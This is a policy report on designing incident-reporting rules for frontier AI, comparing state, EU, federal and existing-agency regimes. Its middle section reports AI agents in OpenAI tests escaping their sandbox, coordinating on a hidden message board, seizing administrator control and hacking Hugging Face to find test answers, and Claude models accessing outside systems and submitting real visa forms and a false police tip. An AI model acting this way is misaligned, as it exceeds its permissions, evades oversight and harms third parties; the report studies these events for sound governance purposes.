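# Designing a dedicated regulatory regime for frontier AI that includes safety incident reporting

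## What responsible reporting means and which laws now require it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train them at great expense and sell access to them as chatbots and as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. They belong to a wider class called foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can power many applications. "Most capable" would be hard for a court to apply, so legislators use a proxy, the number of computing operations used in training. The common threshold is 10^26 operations. About 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach it in 29 days. A company or person that trains a general-purpose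 model above such a threshold is a frontier developer.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. If it could have caused harm but didn't, the event is a near miss. Suppose a model under test escapes its closed test environment and gets into a hospital's network. If it corrupts patient records, people may get hurt. If an engineer notices odd traffic and cuts the connection before anyone is hurt, the event is a near miss. The fault in the model and the lesson from it are the same in both cases, which is why aviation safety systems collect near misses as well as crashes.

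Hardly anyone outside the company would hear of the near miss, though, and outsiders can compile only what becomes public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) looked at the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI set up. The database held more than 2,000 reports, all about tangible harm from systems already in use and none about vulnerabilities, anticipated risks or near misses. A government that wants to know about those has to get the information from developers.

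Each statute requires developers to report only some of the incidents that fit this broad definition. The California and New York frontier laws and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, all use the term "critical safety incident", but their definitions differ. New York's covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy) only if it results in death or injury, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein. The *FRONTIER Act* would cover the theft even without such harm. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which it defines mainly by harm that has already occurred.

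### What developers would report, and to whom

Kolt and colleagues published the most developed account of what reporting by frontier developers is for. The ten authors came from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, a developer that would itself have to report. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind. The paper proposes a scheme that nobody had tried, and supports it largely with evidence from practice in aviation, healthcare and finance. Its term "responsible reporting" covers both incident reports and standing information about what a company is building and how it guards against accidents.

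Kolt and colleagues give responsible reporting three goals: risk awareness, better industry practice and regulatory visibility. Risk awareness matters because people cannot fix failures they have not heard of, and frontier models often have abilities that their makers did not predict. Regulatory visibility lets governments respond to what they learn, for example by proposing further tests for a model with new biological or hacking abilities. Without this information, regulators will write rules for outdated technology. Kolt and colleagues point to the early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not deal with foundation models.

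Industry practice should improve in two ways, on their account. A developer that reads about a rival's failure can change its own safeguards, customer screening or emergency plans before the same thing happens to it. And a developer that knows outsiders will read its test results has less to gain from cutting corners to ship sooner. Of the goals, this one has the least evidence. Airlines and hospitals do share lessons, but they are numerous and their technology is mature. A handful of AI companies in a race could react differently. If they learn that a competitor's model has an alarming new ability, they might rush to match it.

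The framework sorts information into categories that determine who may read it. Development and deployment information goes only to government. It covers current and planned training runs (architecture, computing power, data, training objectives) and how customers use the finished models. Most of this would be valuable to competitors. Information on risks and harms goes to government, other participating developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. It includes safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of incidents, including near misses. The same readers receive information on mitigations, meaning technical safeguards and a company's internal controls. Kolt and colleagues also ask companies to report when these controls failed or the company did not apply them.

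An incident report under this scheme would describe the hazardous use that the developer observed and leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. An appendix on cybersecurity gives examples of reportable events, such as a system finding new software vulnerabilities, writing malware that criminals then used, or helping someone gain unauthorised access to a network. The developer would also file a complete report on any theft or leak of model weights by an outsider or an employee. It would disclose the locations of its data centres and the known vulnerabilities in its own software only to government.

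An agency needs routine information about AI models to make sense of incident reports. If it receives a short notice about a model it has never heard of, it cannot tell how widely people use that model or whether the developer has built other products on it. This is one reason the new frontier laws pair incident reporting with regular publications about models and safety plans.

The categories overlap, as Kolt and colleagues admit. A new technique for keeping a model within its instructions is a safeguard, but it is also a commercial advantage that the developer may not want to share with competitors. They offer long lists of examples instead of a definition. They give less space to a harder problem, which is that some information about "risks and harms" is very dangerous to share. Under their biosecurity list, rivals and outside academics would receive evidence that a model can explain how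 to acquire or synthesise a controlled pathogen. They expect the experts and government to maintain tight information security, and they suggest that a developer might show dangerous findings to some government bodies and not others. A drafter should probably go further and sort reports by how dangerous the details are as well as by subject.

In their view, government recipients need the ability to keep secrets, technical competence, the legal power and resources to respond, and independence. They expect that governments will have to build this combination and that it will take time and scarce talent. They also doubt that one office has to receive every report, since a cybersecurity agency may be better able to assess some and a biosecurity agency others. They leave open whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after a model's release or when the model crosses some threshold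 of capability or risk.

### Why developers might stay silent

Kolt and colleagues describe legitimate reasons a developer may have for not reporting a serious fault in its own model. A report may reveal trade secrets, damage the company's reputation and sales, or increase its legal liability. Because of that liability, a duty to disclose test results can also discourage testing, since a company cannot be made to disclose faults it never looked for.

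The fourth reason is that rivals have trouble coordinating, which makes the other problems worse. If one company reports faithfully while its competitors do not, it will look like the most dangerous firm in the industry. Every company might be willing to report if all the others did, and still decline to go first.

Four more obstacles would remain even if every developer were willing to report. Smaller developers may lack the staff to collect and document the required information. Developers may misreport, by mistake or on purpose, and a regulator will often struggle to notice because the report is its only account of the event. Reports can also be information hazards, since a thief or an untrustworthy recipient may learn from one how to cause the harm it describes. Finally, if the office receiving reports lacks the staff to protect, analyse and act on them, developers bear the burden of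 reporting with very little benefit to the public.

### The voluntary route and the regulatory route

Kolt and colleagues describe two ways to overcome these obstacles. In the voluntary approach, developers commit to taking part, with or without accompanying regulation. Differential disclosure protects trade secrets by withholding commercially sensitive information from rivals. Anonymised reporting protects reputations by letting other developers and outside experts read about an incident while only the government learns whose model was involved. To address the coordination problem, companies commit jointly in advance, possibly by paying into a bond that they get back gradually as long as they participate in good faith.

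Each of these devices helps somewhat, but each has limits. Anonymity is hard to preserve in an industry with so few companies, and Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may guess the developer from the tests a report describes. The bond requires someone to hold the money and judge good faith, which is already the job of a small regulator. Voluntary arrangements also leave liability unchanged, because companies' promises to each other do not bind an injured customer or a state prosecutor.

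The US federal government currently takes a voluntary approach. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The regulatory route makes reporting part of a dedicated regime, which Kolt and colleagues call purpose-built: a statute written for frontier AI that sets reporting duties and provides for a receiving body, funding, protections and penalties. Only a government can supply three of the tools this route uses: a liability safe harbour, government resourcing and enforcement. A liability safe harbour protects developers who meet set conditions from specified legal consequences of reporting; environmental and financial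 regulation already contain models for it. Government resourcing pays for an office that can protect and analyse the reports it receives and help developers file them. Enforcement means sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, perhaps with regulator-approved auditors to help detect it. One of the two regimes Kolt and colleagues cited in 2024 was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. A drafter might therefore conclude that these tools belong in a statute.

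The three tools depend on each other. A safe harbour alone reduces the legal risk of reporting but doesn't penalise silence, so a developer that fears bad publicity more than lawsuits will still keep quiet. If nobody checks reports, it may even reward a company for filing a vague one to gain the protection. Funding alone produces a well-staffed office that receives no reports. Penalties alone give a developer's lawyers a reason to define an incident as narrowly as they can and to discourage staff from writing things down, and they are a weak threat if the office has no engineers who could recognise a false account. The FRONTIER Act already draws this kind of criticism. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the head of the scheme without Senate confirmation.

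Some arithmetic shows how much the tools depend on each other. Suppose a report costs the developer C in lawsuits and lost business, a hidden incident has probability p of coming out anyway, and the fine for hiding it is F. If exposure brings the same cost C plus the fine, concealment costs p(C + F) on average. A developer that considers only money will then report when C < p(C + F), which means F > C(1 − p)/p. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the fine has to be more than nine times the cost of reporting. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which on these assumptions would sway only a developer whose report costs it less than about $111,000. A safe harbour lowers C and a competent office raises p, so both reduce the fine needed. Real companies also worry about employees who talk and about the extra disgrace of a cover-up, so the calculation overstates the temptation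 to hide incidents. It still suggests that no fine a legislature is likely to pass would be enough on its own to make developers report.

Bommasani and colleagues, whom California's governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice on AI policy, also favour a reporting system, which they call "adverse event reporting". They argue that even perfect safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome. But they think existing regulators could act on much of what the reports reveal, perhaps without any powers specific to AI. That leaves open how much of a dedicated regime a legislature needs.

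### The laws as they stood in December 2026

Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed an amendment that gave it its final form. The amendment aligned the act's thresholds and some key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline, as Wiley Rein's alert explains. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

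Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (June 2026). By July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed it with the California and New York laws as a state frontier-safety statute. Readers who plan to rely on it should check the enrolled text for the governor's signature, the effective date and the office that receives reports.

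The EU AI Act is older than all of these and applies in stages. It entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. The July 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show how they comply. The Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, whether or not they sign the Code.

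Congress has passed no comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which they later broke into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, with a floor vote on a combined package possible in December.

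There is no sign that the hearing took place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico story reporting that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill in November and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The dispute is partly about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The July text would stop states from imposing their own new incident-reporting obligations. Trahan's 19 November summary changes this to a federal minimum that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast published *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) ten days later.

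H.R. 9925 will almost certainly have to be reintroduced, because bills lapse when a Congress ends and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president. AP found in early December that mandatory incident reporting was among the leading proposals, but that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on preemption. For now, only California's and the EU's duties certainly bind frontier developers. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

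| Instrument | Date | Status, December 2026 | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services (reports); Attorney General (enforcement) |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services (reports); Attorney General (enforcement) |
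| Illinois SB 315 | Passed May 2026 | Passed by the legislature; signature unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Act in force 1 August 2024; Code published 10 July 2025 | General-purpose model duties apply since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; Code voluntary | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Bill in committee, under revision | Proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

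## The 2026 incidents that tested the rules

The first serious test of the California and EU reporting duties came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken actions nobody had asked for on real websites, some run by government agencies. Both companies have published enough to show, date by date, that the reporting rules contributed very little in either case.

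### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online and went to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

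In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after a shared software service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not realise the message board existed. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

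Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had detected it with its own monitoring and reported it to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack, but not which model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. On 20 July, after the two companies compared findings, OpenAI concluded that its own models were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

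Hugging Face discovered the break-in first and stopped it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face went public. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its post of 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is accurate for OpenAI's own network. OpenAI might have discovered the hack anyway, because its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The agents had also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI was still notifying the services' owners on 28 July. The full public account came 46 days after the break-in began.

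### What the law required of OpenAI

California's SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. A deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Lawmakers had narrowed the bill's hacking provision to cases of physical harm, as San Francisco Public Press reported, and the breach injured nobody. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

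OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. It is less clear whether OpenAI was required to. The relevant duties under the EU AI Act apply once a developer places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and the model chiefly responsible was never released. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also played a part in the break-in, which strengthens the case that OpenAI had to report if that model was already on sale in Europe. In any case, the Commission could not have penalized a failure to report in July, because its enforcement powers had not yet begun.

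The Next Web wrote about a second OpenAI case, which is even harder to fit into the rules. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and exchanged about 18,000 posts there over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and filed an EU report, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, but it has no obvious deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without doing measurable damage.

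Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach therefore comes from companies that chose to publish. OpenAI also let in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Under the terms Mission Local describes, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. That period excluded May, when OpenAI staff first saw the warning signs. Nobody outside the company has established who knew about them then, or why the information did not reach the people who handled the July alerts.

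### Anthropic's October disclosures

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped the tests the same day. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

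The first search was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did during a test, but missed a batch that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the missing batch in August while assembling files for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found nothing else as severe and moved on to milder cases.

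Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the milder cases. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

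Twenty of the forms were US visa applications. The State Department did not process them because all were incomplete, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The dates are less certain. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the opinion outlet PJ Media, places 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the same months without a year. It describes a model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real one.

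On 18 July, during an automated test on randomly selected websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. A spam filter stopped it before it reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes a police statement calling the delay "unacceptable".

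In this case the developer found out first, and there is no sign that either recipient had noticed anything odd. Anthropic's disclosures also seem to have been voluntary, since an incomplete visa form and a blocked tip are much less serious than the harms California's law covers. But it chose to withhold the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned which agencies were involved because the police issued a statement and the State Department answered reporters' questions.

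| Event | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face had already found the intrusion) |
| Fourth Claude hacking incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September |
| Visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026, as PJ Media dates them | Late September 2026 | 8 October |
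| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

### How governments reacted

The White House responded fastest. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. It called the process "not optional", but its statement included no penalty for staying silent, as PJ Media noted, and Congress had passed no incident-reporting statute for the task force to enforce. Within days the task force began work on a reporting process, and three federal agencies published guidance on handling incidents in training and testing. Hoefer explains that the guidance counts an agent's significant breach of its operator's controls as an incident even if nobody outside the company is affected. That definition fits the summer's events much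 better than SB 53 does, but the guidance is voluntary.

The European Commission took less public action. After OpenAI filed its report on the German wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that incident reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take, and that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. The Commission had not announced any enforcement steps when The Next Web covered the filing.

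On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unfair or fraudulent business practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports an allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told state investigators of more than 80. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested it. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

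If Bonta's numbers are right, about two thirds of these events were not public until the state investigated. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he also complained that OpenAI had not given detailed information on dozens of them. So eleven months after California's frontier law took effect, the state was still trying to get basic facts about incidents and was suing under a law written for ordinary business misconduct.

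### What a drafter has to decide

Legislators have to decide whether a duty to report depends on harm, and whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. A rule limited to serious harm from released models would have missed nearly all the incidents described here. But one company may have had more than 80 losses of control, so requiring a report of every odd action by a test model could overwhelm a small office. GovAI recommends covering near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, but reserving independent investigations for the sufficiently serious ones.

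The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. SB 53 generally allows 15 days. If OpenAI's discovery on 5 July had started the 15 days, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the agents finished at Hugging Face. If the late-May observation had started them, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. But the May observation probably looked minor to the staff who made it, and a drafter cannot assume that staff will recognise the first sign of a serious incident.

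A reporting deadline has no effect until the developer knows about the incident. In the Philadelphia case, the call to the police came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic didn't discover the incident until day 72. Even a rule requiring notice within an hour of discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days. To speed up discovery, a law would have to make developers monitor their tests or search the records afterwards. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts give some idea of how much material that could involve.

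A drafter may also need a separate duty to notify affected parties. A confidential report to a state emergency office would not by itself have informed the Philadelphia police that a tip was false, or the other account owners that OpenAI's agents had been using their credentials. Publication helps other developers too, as Kolt and colleagues expected. Anthropic's review is a fairly good example. It began two days after OpenAI's announcement, and might have started later, or not at all, if OpenAI had told only a government office.

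However, candour can expose a company to legal risk. Bonta's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own statements to his investigators, and he is now using it against the company in court. That may be proper, since OpenAI may have broken the law. But lawyers at other developers will read the complaint before advising how much to disclose voluntarily, so a legislature that wants early, detailed reports has to decide how they may be used.

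## Choosing between a new statute and additions to existing law

Federal agencies already collect reports of hacks, car crashes and faulty medical devices. A legislature that wants incident reports from frontier developers could add AI to one of these systems and spare itself the work of writing a dedicated regime. Whether that would succeed depends on the details of each law, and a drafter can check them with five questions:

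1. Does the law cover the developer? Many reporting duties fall on the victim of an incident, or only on companies in one industry.
2. Does it cover events without harm? A law that requires an injury or a crash would miss most of what happened in 2026.
3. Does the recipient understand AI? Someone has to be able to tell a badly built test from a model that is getting around its controls.
4. Does the law protect the reporter? A developer's lawyers will ask who can use the report against the company.
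5. Can someone act on the report? Acting could mean ordering a fix, warning other companies or at least demanding more information.

If the law doesn't cover the developer, the answers to the other questions hardly matter, because no report will arrive. A legislature can accept partial answers to those questions or improve them later.

### Cybersecurity and securities law

The existing law that fits most closely is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Congress left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's 2024 proposed rule would require a company in one of 16 critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule would probably cover the large developers.

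No private company has to comply with CIRCIA yet. CISA missed a statutory deadline of October 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review) gives early 2027 as the likely effective date. Until then, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, and the final text may change who else must report.

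CIRCIA's main weakness for AI is that it relies on the victim to report. Jaikaran's *CIRCIA* (2024), a briefing for Congress, describes a reporting duty for companies that have suffered an attack. In the Hugging Face breach, that duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, which went to law enforcement anyway.

OpenAI might still have owed a report as the victim of its own agents. On 5 July its staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. If that counted as a substantial incident, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. But OpenAI would have had good arguments for not reporting. The proposed rule exempts approved penetration testing, in which a company lets people attack its systems to find weak points, and OpenAI was running a hacking test. Congress could settle the matter by specifying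 in the law that a company's own agent can count as an intruder.

CISA knows more about hacking than about AI models. In November it issued a more detailed reporting form, which Mascellino describes. The form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and it classifies the observed activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what human attackers do. A developer whose model had left its test environment would have trouble filling it in. CIRCIA gives fairly good protection to those who report incidents, and CISA can issue subpoenas and warn likely targets, but it cannot make a developer change a model.

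A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule already requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists this among the duties that will continue alongside CIRCIA. The rule applies to an AI developer only if it is publicly traded, as Google's parent company and Meta are. Anthropic filed for a public offering in October, according to a caption in Hoefer's article.

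The SEC's definition concerns the company's own information systems, so a false tip on a police website would fall outside it. Materiality is also harder to reach for larger companies, since a breach that would bankrupt a start-up may not matter to shareholders of a trillion-dollar company. The disclosure is a public filing written for investors, and any plaintiff can read it. The SEC can punish a company for a misleading filing but can do little about the fault in the model.

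### Product safety law

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports on automated cars since June 2021. Under the June 2025 version of its order, manufacturers and operators must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it. NHTSA has engineers who understand automated driving, and it can order recalls. But the order covers only crashes, and only companies that make or operate vehicles, so it does not apply to a chatbot developer.

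The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a better trigger for reporting. A manufacturer of medical devices must report within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The second requirement covers near misses, and a drafter could reasonably copy its plain wording, which has been in use for decades. FDA rules also provide that a report is not an admission of fault.

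Unfortunately, the duty to report on a medical device depends on what the manufacturer intends the product for. A developer that sells a general-purpose chatbot and doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment generally has no medical device to report on, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford propose applying the method of these systems to frontier AI. They argue that many risks depend on how people use a model and appear only after release, so earlier testing will miss them. Their system would collect structured reports from downstream users as well as developers. Neither NHTSA nor the FDA could run it for general-purpose models under its current powers.

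### The FTC and the Defense Production Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy, including those of frontier developers, but it has no general rule requiring these developers to report incidents. Its narrower reporting rules cover things like customer data. For example, the Safeguards Rule requires certain financial companies to notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering a breach that affects at least 500 consumers. Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* mentions this rule as one of several overlapping duties.

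The FTC can order a company to produce documents and answer questions in writing, but it first has to know there is something to ask about, so it is more useful as a backstop. If a developer publicly promises to disclose incidents and then hides one, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive, but it can usually seek fines only if the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the government collect information about industries that matter to national defence. President Biden's 2023 executive order used this power to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No system exceeded that threshold when *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described it. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would require quarterly reports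 on training plans, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests.

Of the channels considered here, only this one was designed for frontier developers, and it required reports whether or not harm had occurred. It was poorly suited to reporting incidents, however, because a quarterly report can arrive three months after the event. A president can set up this kind of reporting without Congress, but the next president can end it on the first day in office. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule.

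| Law | When a report is due, and to whom | Covers the developer? | Covers events without harm? | Recipient understands AI? | Protects the reporter? | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (final rule pending) | 72 hours after reasonable belief in a substantial cyber incident; CISA | Mostly as a victim | Yes, if a system is compromised | Partly | Yes | Subpoenas, warnings |
| SEC disclosure rule | 4 business days after finding a cyber incident material; SEC, in a public filing | If publicly traded | Yes, if material to investors | Little | Little | Action over misleading filings |
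| FTC powers | No general duty to report | Yes | Yes, but only if the FTC asks | Partly | No | Investigations, orders |
| NHTSA crash order | 5 days after notice of a serious crash; NHTSA | Only as a vehicle maker or operator | No | For driving | Little | Recalls |
| FDA device reports | 30 days after learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction; FDA | Only as a device maker | Yes, for malfunctions | For medical devices | Partly | Recalls |
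| 2023 order's proposed rule (order rescinded) | Quarterly; Commerce Department | Yes | Yes | Partly | Confidentiality | Follow-up questions |

### The case for extending existing law

None of the six passes every test, but a supporter of extending existing law could answer that Congress only has to fix one of them, and that doing so would be quicker and safer than creating a new institution.

Existing regulators have enforcement powers that new AI offices tend to lack. The best evidence is a working paper, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). "Middle powers" here are places that host no frontier developer but still matter as markets or rule-makers, such as the EU, the UK, Brazil, India and Korea. The paper counts 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI. Governments created 31 of these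 specifically for AI, and only four of the 31 have enforcement powers, including one Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Across all 144 bodies, 48 percent have such powers, which means that about 65 of the 113 older bodies do.

Existing regulators also have a relationship with the companies they supervise. Schwab and colleagues found five AI instruments in finance, none of which creates a statutory duty. They still classed 15 of the instruments' 21 provisions as enforceable in practice, because a bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect the supervisor to raise it at the next inspection. Some financial regulators already require firms to look at related incidents together to find a common cause, which no AI instrument in the study requires.

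Using existing law can be faster than passing a new statute. NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order under powers it already held, without waiting for Congress, but the FRONTIER Act is about to lapse with the current Congress.

A new statute would also add to the many reporting requirements that already exist. A federal council that CIRCIA set up counted more than 50 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, Jaikaran notes, not including state rules. An AI agent that breaks into another company could easily trigger several of them, and the engineers trying to contain the agent would also have to fill in the forms. Under CIRCIA, Cooley explains, CISA can sign agreements with other agencies so that one report satisfies both. *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised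 in September that the final rule would fit in with existing requirements.

The administration's AI Action Plan also calls for building AI into existing incident response doctrine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a sweeping new database would burden developers and collect information nobody needs.

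### What happened in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues also searched government texts for provisions on incident reporting. They found 27 that require or recommend some kind of report, and recorded 78 places where they had looked for one and confirmed there was none. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law.

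In the study, a working duty to report has four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a time limit, and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence. Only three have both a time limit and a consequence. Two of those are EU law, and the other applies to Brazilian courts that use generative AI.

Eight of the 27 provisions borrow a reporting channel from another field, such as money laundering, cybersecurity or data protection. Seven of the eight are in guidance. The exception, a set of Indian rules for online intermediaries, is binding but sets no time limit for reporting. Borrowed channels also tend to keep their original triggers, so there may be no duty to report even a serious AI failure if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

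Korea has a binding AI statute with a computing threshold, but it creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only AI incident reports go from financial companies to the financial supervisor, under voluntary guidelines. When the study came out, Korea's government was consulting on a rule for developers of high-performance AI that may fill part of the gap.

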